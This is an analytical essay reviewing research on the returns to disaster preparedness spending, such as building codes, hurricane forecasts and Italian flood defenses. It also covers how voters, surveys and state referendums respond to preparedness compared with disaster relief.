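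Some kinds of mitigation may work much better than others. *The Effects of Adaptation Measures on Hurricane Induced Property Losses* (Davlasheridze 2013), an earlier draft covering 864 counties from 1989 to 2009, found the greatest benefit from hazard planning, public awareness and warning systems. Major structural projects, such as dams and levees, were associated with higher losses. One possible reason is moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Levees may also attract new building to the land behind them, or fail in storms beyond their design. But governments also build levees where they expect damage, which would produce the same pattern even if every levee worked. The published study found that mitigation and planning spending reduced losses overall, so the draft is not good evidence that the grants increase losses.

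Other estimates are lower than Healy and Malhotra's. *Ancestry diversity and investment in hazard mitigation* (2021) reports that American studies tracking federal programs over time found savings of $1.15 to $7 per dollar spent. It also cites a $261 million dune system that saved governments $46 million after Hurricane Sandy, or about 20 cents per dollar. That figure covers only one storm and excludes homeowners' savings, so the dunes' full return could be much higher.

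### Houses on the same street

Building codes allow a better comparison, because old and new houses often stand side by side in the path of a disaster. California began requiring fire-resistant roofs on new homes in hazardous areas in the mid-1990s, after a 1991 fire in Oakland killed 25 people. In 2008 it extended the rules to siding, vents, windows and decks.

In *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2021), Baylis and Boomhower assembled records of 55,408 houses inside the boundaries of 112 wildfires in five western states. The fires destroyed 39% of them. The researchers compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so the houses faced much the same flames, wind and firefighting effort.

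A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a reduction of roughly 40%. The improvement began with houses built around the time the building codes changed. In places without such codes, newer houses did little better than older ones, so a general improvement in construction probably doesn't explain the difference. The codes also protected neighbors. Having one older house within 10 meters raised a home's risk of destruction by about 2 percentage points, while having one built under the codes added almost no risk.

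Baylis and Boomhower then worked out where the code pays for itself. Compliance adds about $15,660 to the cost of a new house, and losing the house costs about $978,000, including its contents, temporary housing and clean-up. They estimated that the required measures cut the chance of destruction in a fire by 19.5 percentage points, after allowing for the third of owners who would have taken them anyway. The measures therefore save an average of about $191,000 each time a wildfire reaches the house.

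Whether the building code justifies its cost depends on how often fires occur. With a 40-year life and a 5% discount rate, the code breaks even for an isolated house if the yearly chance of a damaging wildfire is about 0.45%. With four close neighbors who also benefit, the break-even chance falls to 0.27%. Bringing an existing house up to the code costs about $62,760, which is worthwhile only where the hazard is extreme. The survival rates come from real fires, but the fire probabilities come from a US Forest Service model, so these estimates rest only partly on observed losses. The later journal version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), again found large benefits to both the houses themselves and their neighbors.

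Insurance claims from Florida also support strict building codes. The state adopted a new code in 2001, after Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of paid claims and found that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%. They estimated that it saved $6 for each $1 of added construction cost and recovered that cost in about eight years.

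Their comparison is coarser than the one for California. Baylis and Boomhower note that it relies on yearly claims by zip code, and that a small study of several hundred homes in one 2004 hurricane reached a conflicting result. The claims date from 2001 to 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, a period that included the very active hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Because the dollar savings depend on how many storms arrive, the percentage reduction is a more reliable guide to other decades.

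These results show that stronger buildings survive, which is also the aim of many mitigation grants. But the results, like the modelled ratios for building codes, mostly reflect private spending, not a government's preparedness budget.

### Better hurricane forecasts

The federal government does pay for forecasting, which is a form of preparedness. After the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, it set up a program to improve predictions of hurricane paths and wind speeds. *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) studies the 31 hurricanes that struck the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022, comparing counties that had similar wind and rain but forecast errors of different sizes. This method avoids much of the bias that arises when governments choose where to spend, since nobody decides which county will get a bad forecast.

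When forecasters underestimated the wind by 10 meters per second, damage in a county was about $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast. Molina and Rudik estimate that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes, including deaths and spending on precautions, by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The program to improve hurricane forecasts had a budget of about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, about an eighth of the saving from one average hurricane.

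The program accounts for only part of the improvement in wind speed forecasts. They were already improving by about 0.4% a year before 2007, compared with 3% a year afterwards, and some of the later gains may have come from satellites and computers that other budgets paid for. The agency that runs the program also funded the research. Still, even if the program produced only a tenth of the improvement, the savings from better forecasts during one average hurricane would cover most of its ten-year budget.

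### Italy's flood defenses

Most preparedness money goes to less exceptional projects. Blando (2026), in *Ranking the wrong places*, studied this spending in Italy using a national register of about 28,000 flood and landslide protection works, with €21.5 billion of funding. Nearly half of the money, €10 billion, was for works that nobody had started building.

Blando tested whether finished defenses reduced later emergencies by comparing municipalities within the same province and year, so that their weather was similar. Of these, 882 completed their first flood-defense work between 2016 and 2021, and 2,122 also had funding but finished later or not at all. The outcome was whether a municipality ordered any emergency public works in a given year. Before completion, this happened in 20% of years, and the two groups followed similar trends.

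In the three years after completion, the chance of emergency works fell by 1.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a 3.7-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. The data therefore rule out a reduction of more than about a fifth, but are consistent with a smaller one or none.

This does not prove that prevention fails, as Blando also stresses. The test measures whether emergency works occurred, not how much they cost or how much damage the flood did. A wall that turns a €10 million flood into a €1 million flood would look useless if the town still had to clear one road. Three years is also a short time to judge a flood defense. One designed for a flood with a 2% yearly chance has about a 6% chance of facing such a flood in three years.

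The interval also includes effects large enough to be worthwhile. Healy and Malhotra's formula implies that doubling preparedness spending in a county that already spends a lot per person would reduce damage by about 7%. A 7% reduction in Italy's emergency works would be 1.4 percentage points, which is close to the measured change and far too small for this test to distinguish from zero.

Italy spent little of its prevention money in the provinces with the worst flood losses. Blando ranked 70 provinces by prevention funding per head. The ten with the most funding per head suffered 6.8% of the flood damage recorded after 2014, while ten provinces chosen at random would have suffered about 12.6%. The ten provinces with the worst losses had 66% of the damage and 13.2% of the residents, but received 8.5% of the funding.

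Funding did not match the damage of 2005 to 2014 either, so its mismatch with later damage is unlikely to be mainly the result of defenses that worked very well. A better justification for the allocation is that money tended to go where floodwater originates. Works there could protect towns in other provinces, since the median province receives 68% of its floodwater from outside its borders. But the provinces that generate the most floodwater also had the largest share of funding that never reached construction.

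The 2023 Emilia-Romagna floods also strongly affect these comparisons, because five provinces they hit account for 47% of the damage recorded from 2015 to 2024. The damage records are incomplete, and satellite images suggest that they miss about three-quarters of the cases in which land in a province flooded.

Even so, Italy probably had the information to do better. Blando used the country's public flood hazard map to pick ten provinces and repeated the test from eleven starting years. On average, those ten suffered 44% of later damage, against 20% for a random ten. The map dates from 2021, after all the starting years, so hindsight may have improved the result. But provinces chosen by averaging an older map with the European Union's index of local vulnerability still suffered 24% of the damage after 2014, about twice the random share. These figures are shares of the damage that occurred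 and don't estimate how much of it defenses there would have prevented.

In Italy, neither the number of new prevention projects nor their funding rose in the three years after a province recorded a flood or landslide. The number of smaller, repair-sized works rose by 23% in the year of the disaster, without a matching rise in funding. Healy and Malhotra found a similar difference in the United States. Relief spending rose significantly with the damage a county suffered in the same election cycle, but preparedness spending did not, even though the largest federal mitigation grant becomes available only after a disaster.

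## How election returns respond to relief and preparedness spending

Healy and Malhotra argue that governments neglect preparedness because it wins no votes. They used the same county spending records as in their damage estimates to study retrospective voting, in which people reward or punish incumbents for what happened during their term. The president's party gained votes in counties that received more relief, but not in counties that received more preparedness money.

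### Five presidential elections

The data cover the elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. For each county and election, Healy and Malhotra took the percentage of the vote that went to the party holding the White House and related it to damage and federal spending in the three years before the election:

vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

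Damage and spending again enter as ln(dollars per head + 1), with the same kind of county and year effects as in the damage estimates. The coefficients b and c therefore depend on whether a county swung toward the president's party when it received more than was usual for that county and that year. The main version also includes preparedness spending from the previous election cycle.

| | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in vote share when spending rises from $1 to $10 a head | Rough 95% range |
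|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 0.454 | 0.133 | +0.77 points | +0.33 to +1.22 |
| Preparedness | −0.136 | 0.104 | −0.23 points | −0.58 to +0.12 |

The last column and the −0.23 are calculated from the published coefficients. An increase from $1 to $10 a head is large, since about a third of county-election observations had more than $1 of relief per head and only 7% had more than $10. A gain of 0.77 points would still matter in a close state. A simpler model without past preparedness spending has a relief coefficient of 0.347, which lowers the gain to about 0.6 points.

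The negative coefficient on preparedness spending is weak evidence that such spending loses votes. When Healy and Malhotra left out one election at a time, the coefficient ranged from −0.189 to 0.007 and was never statistically significant. They could, however, reject the hypothesis that relief and preparedness spending have the same coefficient.

They also calculated that one extra vote costs about $27,000 in relief. Raising relief by 1% nationwide would cost about $122 million over four years and win about 4,500 votes, or 0.0045% of 100 million. This assumes that the increase wins votes in every county, although 55% of the observations had no relief to increase. If the counties with relief held half the voters, each extra vote would cost about $54,000. Counting only the three years of spending that the regression covers would cut either figure by a quarter. Taxpayers cover this high cost,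 not the president's campaign.

Healy and Malhotra cite a similar estimate by the political scientist Jowei Chen, who studied relief after Florida's 2004 hurricanes. Chen estimated that each vote relief won for President Bush cost about $21,000 in politically moderate precincts and $7,000 in Republican ones. Relief won him no votes in Democratic precincts.

Presidents don't distribute relief at random, which makes its effect on votes harder to measure. For the same damage, a county received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party in the previous election. The regression controls for that previous vote, but it would overstate relief's effect if administrations also sent money to counties they expected to shift toward their party. Preparedness spending did not favor counties that had supported the president's party, perhaps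 because politicians do not expect it to win votes.

### Why voters might reward only relief

Most of the relief in the data went directly to people, such as farmers who had lost their crops. The rest was collective relief, which paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra separated the two and found that only direct payments won votes. The coefficient was about 0.52 (standard error 0.13) for direct payments and −0.05 (0.16) for collective relief.

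Individuals received only 0.4% of preparedness spending, so the main finding is largely a comparison between checks that people receive after a disaster and public works that governments build before one. Public spending on shared needs won no votes before or after a disaster. Voters may care more about whether they personally receive money than about when the government spends it.

A better test would be a preparedness program that pays households directly, for example to raise their homes above flood level. The coefficient for these payments was about −0.1, but its standard error was above 0.5, so the data are consistent with a large penalty, no effect, or a reward bigger than the one for relief checks.

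Healy and Malhotra also considered whether voters credit the wrong president, since many projects outlast a term. About 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that started and finished within one term, and this spending won no votes either. Confusion over who started a project is therefore probably not the main reason voters fail to reward preparedness. But a levee finished in 1999 may not face a serious flood until 2010, and the 2000 election returns can't include any credit voters give after that flood.

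Short memories don't seem to explain the result, because relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Voters could still care little about damage they will avoid in ten years. This test does not address that kind of shortsightedness, which would matter more for preparedness.

Voters might not reward preparedness spending because they don't notice small projects. Healy and Malhotra looked for a level of spending above which preparedness began to win votes, and found none. But a project's size is only a rough guide to its visibility, and they had no data on news coverage.

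The most plausible explanation may be that nobody can see the damage a levee prevented. The value of a relief check is obvious to the person who cashes it, but to value a levee, a voter has to imagine a flood that didn't happen. Healy and Malhotra did not test this explanation, and Malhotra later acknowledged in an article for Good Authority, a political science site, that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

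### How much the flat response proves

Voters had very little preparedness spending to respond to. Excluding firefighting grants, it averaged between $0.53 and $1.59 per person in each three-year period, and about two-thirds of the observations had none. Relief averaged between $5 and $68 per person. Many voters who would have approved of the preparedness projects probably never heard of them.

The logarithms also make the contrast look sharper than it is for the next dollar spent. In the 2000 cycle, relief averaged $34.50 a head and preparedness $1.59. For a county at those averages, the coefficients imply the following effects of one more dollar a head:

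- on relief, a gain of about 0.013 points
- on preparedness, anything from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 0.02 points, with a best estimate of a 0.04-point loss

The data show that preparedness wins fewer votes than relief at the same level of spending. But given how much the government already spends on relief, an extra dollar of preparedness might still win as many votes as an extra dollar of relief.

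Surveys suggest that many people approve of prevention, but they can still vote on the economy or out of party loyalty. A flat response therefore doesn't mean that voters disapprove of preparedness or don't care about it. The regression also misses any credit that a president earns nationwide for taking disasters seriously, because it detects only differences between counties, and the year effects absorb any gain that all counties share.

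The main results concern only the president's party. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not significantly reward governors for federal relief or preparedness spending. For senators, the coefficient on preparedness was close to zero but too imprecise to support a conclusion. They did not study House members, or the mayors and councils who decide where people may build. They also counted only federal spending, so they could not test whether voters reward a governor for the state's own flood defenses.

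### Project Impact

Project Impact, a FEMA preparedness program in the late 1990s, may have won votes for the Democrats, who held the White House. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. The program bypassed state governments and made preparedness unusually visible. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote shifted 1.9 percentage points more in the Democrats' favor in Project Impact counties than in other counties.

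Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because they could not control for how FEMA chose the communities. If the agency favored cities and suburbs that were already moving toward the Democrats, the gap would have appeared even without the grants.

The effect also seems too large for the money involved. In a county of 500,000 people, a $1 million grant is $2 a head. Healy and Malhotra's main estimate implies that introducing $2 a head of relief would add about 0.5 points, so the grants would have had to win votes almost four times as effectively as relief. Good publicity might explain an effect that large, but it could easily come from a poor comparison group.

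The Bush administration canceled Project Impact in February 2001, on the same day as an earthquake near Seattle. The program reportedly helped limit the damage. Any votes it had won for the Democrats gave the new administration no reason to keep it.

### Relief in other elections

Four later studies examine disasters and election returns. *Make It Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves) covers American governors and presidents, and *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Bechtel and Hainmueller) covers the aftermath of a German flood. *Do Voters Demand Responsive Governments?* (Cole, Healy and Werker, 2012) uses Indian state elections, and *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Taheri Hosseinkhani, 2025) uses American mayoral elections.

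None of the four papers measures preparedness spending, so they can help test whether voters reward relief but not whether voters ignore preparedness. Some of them repeat the claim that voters ignore preparedness, but they cite Healy and Malhotra for it and add no new evidence.

| Study | Elections | What the researchers measured | Effect on the incumbent's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasper and Reeves | US governors, 1970–2006 | Damage, disaster declarations and refused requests in the previous six months | +4.0 points for a declaration, +2.7 for a refused request |
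| Gasper and Reeves | US presidents, 1972–2004 | The same | +0.5 points for a declaration, −0.9 for refusing one |
| Bechtel and Hainmueller | German federal elections, 1994–2009 | Whether the 2002 flood affected the district | +7.1 points in 2002, +2.0 in 2005 |
| Cole and colleagues | Indian state elections, 1977–1999 | Monsoon rainfall and state relief spending | −3.25 points for each standard deviation of bad rain |
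| Taheri Hosseinkhani | US mayors, 1989–2021 | Whether a disaster struck the state | About +6 points if it came in the last three months, no clear average effect over 12 months |

Bechtel and Hainmueller's German study has the cleanest design. The Elbe flooded in August 2002, about a month before a federal election that most people expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder to lose. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many victims had received money by the time they voted. The study compares the 29 affected districts with the rest of the country. Support for Schröder's Social Democrats had changed by the same amount in both groups between 1994 and 1998. In 2002 it fell by about 3 points in the unaffected districts and rose by about 4 in the affected ones. Monthly polls for the two areas also moved together until July and diverged once the flood began.

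"How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?" (Bechtel and Hainmueller, 2011) estimates that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the Social Democrats' vote share in affected areas by about 7 percentage points in that year's election. This estimate covers the whole response, including the soldiers and the publicity, so it doesn't measure the effect of money alone. The relief fund works out at about €61,000 for each extra vote in 2002, or €49,000 if the votes the party kept in 2005 are also counted. By 2009, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after adding controls.

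Bechtel and Hainmueller's estimates may overstate what relief would achieve elsewhere. They regard their case as an upper bound because the aid was large and came close to the vote. In addition, all but two of the affected districts were in eastern Germany. Using detailed flood maps, Neugart and Rode (2018) found that the governing party's vote share in flooded municipalities was 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points higher in the east than in the west.

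Gasper and Reeves found that when a president refused a governor's request for a disaster declaration, the governor gained votes and the president lost them. No money followed these requests, so voters seem to react to visible effort, or to news coverage of it, as well as to payments. This is hard to reconcile with Healy and Malhotra's finding that only direct payments win votes.

The two studies also differ on whether governors gain from federal help. Voters may notice a declaration shortly before an election more easily than dollars spread over three years, which could explain part of the difference. But the result for governors isn't stable, since Gasper and Reeves found in a supplementary analysis that governors lost votes after declarations in presidential election years. Refusals are also recorded by state, so thousands of county observations reflect far fewer decisions. The researchers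 mention no adjustment for this in their main tables, and the true margins of error may be much wider than the published ones.

In India, relief helped incumbents much less. Cole and colleagues found that state governments spent more on relief after bad monsoons, and that the average increase won back about one-seventh of the votes incumbents lost because of the weather. Doubling that response would have won back about a quarter. The effect is uncertain because the researchers had relief figures only for whole states, and because governments that respond well to a drought may also govern better in other ways.

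The result for mayors is the least reliable of these. Taheri Hosseinkhani counted every city in a state as exposed if a disaster struck anywhere in the state. This kind of error usually makes an effect look smaller, as the study argues, but it is hard to see why a mayor would gain 6 points from a distant flood. Turnout also fell by 1.4 points after disasters, so some of the gain may have come from a change in who voted.

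These studies differ on how long voters remember. Indian voters ignored rainfall and relief from more than a year before the election, and American mayors benefited only from disasters in the three months before the election, but German voters still gave some credit after three years.

Large relief payments do not always help the party in power. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early coverage of the mishandled emergency response had shaped voters' opinions before most of the money arrived.

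### Whether voters punish leaders for bad luck

The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that voters blame incumbents even for events that nobody in government could control, which they call "blind retrospection". *Disasters and Elections* recounts their studies of the 1916 shark attacks along the New Jersey shore and of droughts and floods in 26 presidential elections. Achen and Bartels concluded that the shark attacks reduced President Wilson's vote, and that presidents lose about 1% of the vote in states that are too wet or too dry.

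Other researchers, including Gasper and Reeves, think voters mostly judge leaders by how they respond to disasters. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues argue in *Natural Disasters, 'Partisan Retrospection,' and U.S. Presidential Elections* that party loyalty matters too. Chen found that relief in Florida won votes only in precincts that were not already Democratic, which fits that view.

Evidence that voters punish incumbents for disaster damage is mixed. Healy and Malhotra found that damage had no significant effect on the presidential vote. Gasper and Reeves found a small penalty for presidents and a larger one for governors. The penalty for incumbents in India was larger still.

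This dispute matters for preparedness because voters who punish politicians for damage give them a reason to prevent it, even if those voters never notice preparedness spending. In the United States that incentive looks weak, and smaller than the electoral reward for a disaster declaration. Gasper and Reeves's estimates imply that halving the damage in a county would gain a president about 0.02 points and a governor about 0.09 points, while a disaster declaration would gain them 0.5 and 4 points, respectively.

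In India, by contrast, the ruling coalition loses several points of the vote after a bad monsoon, and relief wins back little of that loss. A government that could protect farms from drought, for example through irrigation, would therefore have an electoral reason to do so. But large irrigation projects take years, and a rival may be in office when the drought comes.

Achen and Bartels treat punishment for bad luck as a sign that voters reason poorly. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, reply that rational voters can produce the same pattern. Suppose two-thirds of incumbents are competent, against half of challengers, and competent leaders prepare better for hurricanes. If no hurricane comes, voters learn nothing about their incumbents and re-elect them all, since incumbents are more likely than challengers to be competent. If a hurricane comes,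 voters see how well prepared their area was and remove the incompetent third. Hurricanes then cut the re-election rate from 100% to 67%, even though voters don't blame incumbents for the weather.

Their formal model shows when this happens. Let θ be the leader's ability, ω the severity of the disaster and ε luck. In the simplest version, the outcome that voters experience is

g = θ − ω + ε

Voters can see how severe the disaster was, so they add ω back and judge the leader exactly as they would have in a quiet year. Disasters have no effect on re-election, and any punishment would be irrational. But the simple version assumes that a disaster does the same harm under a good leader as under a bad one. A more general version is

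g = (θ − ω)^k + ε

If a good leader has an ability of 1.5, a bad one has an ability of 1, and k = 0.5, the gap between their expected outcomes is 0.22 without a disaster and 0.37 with a disaster of severity 0.75. The disaster therefore makes it easier to tell the two apart. This hurts incumbents whom voters expected to be better than the challenger, because voters have more chances to find out otherwise, and helps incumbents whom they expected to be worse. If k is above 1, disasters make differences in ability harder to see, and these effects reverse. Disasters leave rational voters' decisions unchanged on average only when k is exactly 1.

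When voters punish incumbents after disasters, this is weak evidence that the voters are irrational unless researchers also know how disasters affect what voters learn. Ashworth and colleagues add that voters who reward incumbents for relief aren't necessarily rational either.

Cole and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model. If farmers can't tell how much of their lost income is due to the rain and how much to bad government, they should lower their opinion of the government somewhat after a bad year. It is harder to explain why Indian voters ignored relief given two years before an election. Ignoring it would make sense only if a government's ability changed very quickly.

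In Ashworth and colleagues' hurricane example, well-prepared leaders keep their jobs because the storm reveals what they did. If voters learned this way, politicians would have a reason to prepare, so rational learning can't by itself explain why Healy and Malhotra found no reward for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra came close to testing for such learning when they checked whether, after damage, the president's party did better in counties that had received preparedness money in the previous cycle. They found no sign of a reward (coefficient 0.015, standard error 0.030). But in two of the four elections tested, 1996 and 2004, a president of the other party had spent the earlier money.

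## What voters say in surveys and decide in referendums

Election returns show how people voted, but not what they wanted their governments to do about disasters. Surveys let researchers ask about preparedness directly, and referendums let people vote on it without also choosing a politician. Both suggest that most Americans support preparedness, which makes it harder to explain Healy and Malhotra's finding that it won no votes.

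### Support for spending ahead

The most thorough survey is by Gilens and colleagues, who questioned 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They defined relief for respondents as "when government spends later to respond after a disaster occurs", and prevention, their word for preparedness, as "when government spends ahead to prevent a future disaster". They then asked whether respondents wanted more or less of each, and reminded them that spending much more might require a tax increase. When the 2021 respondents had to choose a priority, 69% chose preparedness and 20% chose relief.

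Support was lower among Republicans, Trump voters, people who distrust the federal government and people who see little need for experts. Even so, a strong majority of each group put preparedness ahead of relief, and about half or more wanted to spend more on it.

The 2021 survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic and asked about "natural and public health disasters" together. In 2023 the researchers repeated that wording for a random third of respondents and asked each of the others about only one kind. The percentages below are calculated from their regression tables.

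| | Both kinds, 2021 | Both kinds, 2023 | Natural disasters only, 2023 | Public health disasters only, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want more spending on preparedness | 68% | 62% | 61% | 63% |
| Want more spending on relief | 60% | 57% | 61% | 55% |
| Put preparedness ahead of relief | 69% | 63% | 59% | 67% |

The third column, which covers natural disasters alone, is the most relevant to levees and storm shelters. As many people wanted more relief as wanted more preparedness, and 59% put preparedness first, a clear majority but ten percentage points below the figure the researchers emphasize.

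The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, not a random sample. The researchers weighted the answers by age, income, education and party to match the population. Errors in those weights would probably matter little. Democrats were about 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to put preparedness first, so replacing a tenth of the sample's Republicans with Democrats, or the reverse, would change the overall share by less than 2 points. People who join survey panels may also differ from others in ways that weights can't correct, but only a very large difference would reverse a result of 69% to 20%.

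Some of the support for preparedness clearly existed before respondents read about it in the questionnaire. Before defining preparedness or relief spending, the researchers asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned preparedness and 33% mentioned relief. Those who mentioned preparedness were 11 percentage points more likely to prioritize it later.

The researchers also tested whether arguments would change people's minds. Respondents rated nine reasons to favor preparedness and ten to favor relief, in random order, and said after each set whether they agreed with giving that kind of spending priority. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting preparedness first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among people who had read both sets. The corresponding averages for relief were 0.61 and 0.55, so preparedness's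 lead was 0.19 among people who had read one set and 0.17 among those who had read both.

These answers also show that such opinions can be weakly held. On a scale where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, respondents leaned on average toward putting preparedness ahead of relief and also toward putting relief ahead of preparedness. Many people seem to agree with whatever priority a question proposes, especially after reading arguments for it, so the gap between the two scores is better evidence of their preferences than either score alone.

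### Hypothetical governors

People who want a policy may not vote for the politician who provides it, so Gilens and colleagues asked people to imagine that their governor was running for re-election after one term. They told a random half to imagine they had voted for the governor last time, and the other half to imagine they had not. Each person then rated four versions of the governor. Two had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for more preparedness or more relief, and two had declined to spend more in order to avoid the tax increases and cuts.

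| Type of spending | Score if the governor increased it | Score if the governor did not | Estimated benefit of increasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.129 |
| Relief | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.039 |

On a scale from 0 ("definitely would not vote" for the governor) to 1 ("definitely would"), increasing preparedness raised support 3.3 times as much as increasing relief did. That multiple is imprecise because the effect of relief was small, and the margin of error in that effect alone allows anything from about 2 to 7. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more preparedness and by 1.5 with more relief.

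The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Imagining a past vote for the governor raised the score by only 0.041, about a third of the effect of preparedness, even though past votes are one of the best predictors of future votes in real elections. These governors had no party, opponent or record on anything else, so respondents had little to judge them on except disaster spending.

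In the questionnaire, the governor questions also come after the 19 arguments, one of which was that each $1 of preparedness saves $15. Respondents had also read the case for relief but found it less persuasive. Voters in an ordinary election would not have read either set of arguments.

More importantly, people in the governor test answered questions about relief in general and were not told that they would receive any. In Healy and Malhotra's election data, the relief that won votes was money paid directly to individuals. The test measures whether people think preparedness is the wiser policy, but not the gratitude that even those who think so may feel for a check after a flood.

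### Dividing $100 million

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide a $100 million budget between "preparing for disasters" and "providing disaster relief". Among the 873 people who received no other information, the average share for preparedness was about 44% and the median was 48%, with a 95% confidence interval for the median that excluded 50%.

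Bechtel and Mannino conclude that the public wants to spend significantly less than half of the budget on preparedness, 48%, and they try to explain this "mass opposition". *Preparation versus relief* (2021), an announcement from Bechtel's university, Washington University in St. Louis, also describes the study as an account of what drives opposition. Gilens and colleagues take the same 48% as a sign of mass support, because it is far above the share that governments actually spend. Bechtel and Mannino calculate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so preparedness received around 3% of the combined spending.

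Gilens and colleagues have the better argument. An even split is an arbitrary test of support, since nothing in the economics of disasters implies that half of the money should go to preparedness. These voters wanted more spending on preparedness than they were getting, which is what matters for explaining why governments spend so little.

Still, the 48% is weak evidence about the exact mix people want, because dividing a budget roughly in half is a natural answer for someone who has never thought about the question. In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) first told people what their state spent on preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the state's past losses. As Gilens and colleagues summarize the results, respondents on average wanted about six times the current spending on both, which would keep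 the ratio between them roughly the same. People seem to choose an even split when they start with an empty budget, and something like the existing split when they start with current spending. Both surveys support a larger preparedness budget, but neither establishes how large it should be relative to relief.

Wording may also explain why preparedness received more support in Gilens and colleagues' study than in Bechtel and Mannino's. "Spending ahead to prevent" a disaster sounds as if it will not happen, while "preparing for" one implies that it will.

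Bechtel and Mannino's other main question was about a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million. Some people objected that the river flooded only once every ten years. The researchers randomly set the cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. The dam would be a good investment at any of these prices. It would save an expected $2 million a year, so if it lasted 50 years, its benefit-cost ratio at a 3% discount rate would be about 26 at the lowest price and 3.7 at the highest.

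Support averaged about 68 on a scale from 10 to 100 when the dam cost $2 million, and 63 when it cost $14 million. This sevenfold increase lowered support by less than 5 points, though Bechtel and Mannino stress that voters respond to cost. Most people apparently judged the idea of a dam and paid little attention to the figures. Describing the same answers, Bechtel and Mannino note that more than 30% opposed the dam or were indifferent, while Gilens and colleagues note that more than 60% supported it.

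### Experience and information

Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent relationship between people's exposure to disasters and their support for preparedness, whether they measured exposure by people's own reports or by county records of damage and injuries. The third of respondents who reported the most exposure allocated 0.6 percentage points more of the $100 million to preparedness than the third who reported the least, with a 95% range from −1.3 to +2.5. Any effect of exposure is therefore probably no larger than 2 or 3 points.

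Gilens and colleagues found that people who had suffered serious disaster damage, or whose friends or relatives had, wanted somewhat more spending on both preparedness and relief. But they were no more likely than others to put preparedness first. Experiencing a disaster may raise demand for government help in general without changing the balance between the two. If so, worsening disasters alone will not lead voters to insist on preparedness.

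General values may matter more. Bechtel and Mannino found that patient people gave slightly more to preparedness. *The Moral Foundations of Preparedness* (2024), another survey experiment, links support for federal preparedness spending to concern for care and fairness.

Bechtel and Mannino also told a random third of respondents that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group allocated an average of roughly half of the budget to preparedness, about $5 million more than respondents who read nothing about its benefits. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

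The researchers see this as evidence that voters underestimate what preparedness can do. That is probably true of some voters, but the claim about Katrina was extreme and the shift was modest. Even without the information, people wanted to give preparedness many times its actual share, so ignorance of its returns can't be the main reason budgets are small. Voters may instead lack information about which politicians have funded preparedness and which have neglected it.

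### Preparedness on the ballot

Referendums are a harder test of public support than surveys because the result is binding. Gilens and colleagues searched a national database for state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 on preparing for natural disasters, leaving out broad packages that also covered other issues, and found 12. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters, who approved nine.

| State and year | Purpose | Yes vote |
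|---|---|---|
| California, 1994 | $2 billion in bonds for relief and preparedness after the Northridge earthquake | 45.7% (failed) |
| Missouri, 2000 | Reserve fund for disasters or revenue shortfalls | 59.2% |
| Louisiana, 2002 | Drought protection and water development | 46% (failed) |
| Oregon, 2002 | Bonds to strengthen public education buildings | 55.5% |
| Oregon, 2002 | Bonds to strengthen emergency services buildings | 55.7% |
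| Pennsylvania, 2002 | $100 million in bonds for volunteer fire and emergency services | 72% |
| New Jersey, 2003 | $400 million in bonds for dams and flood control | 59% |
| Rhode Island, 2004 | $10 million in bonds, partly to connect water systems for emergencies | 67.7% |
| California, 2006 | About $4 billion in bonds for levees and flood control | 64.3% |
| Texas, 2019 | About $800 million from state reserves for flood projects | 77.9% |
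| Louisiana, 2020 | Use of a reserve fund for state costs of federally declared disasters | 55% |

Voters approved 82% of the 11 preparedness measures, compared with 75% of all 1,895 measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections from 1990 to 2016. Gilens and colleagues could compare only seven of the 11 with other tax, bond and budget measures on the same state's ballot. Voters approved 71% of those seven and 65% of the other measures.

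Eleven votes are too few to show that preparedness is more popular than other causes. If they were a random sample, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 98%. Three of the measures are also barely about preparedness. Louisiana's 2020 measure paid the costs of past disasters, Missouri's fund also covered budget shortfalls, and California's 1994 bonds were partly for relief. Without those three, voters approved seven of eight measures, so the high approval rate does not depend on including them.

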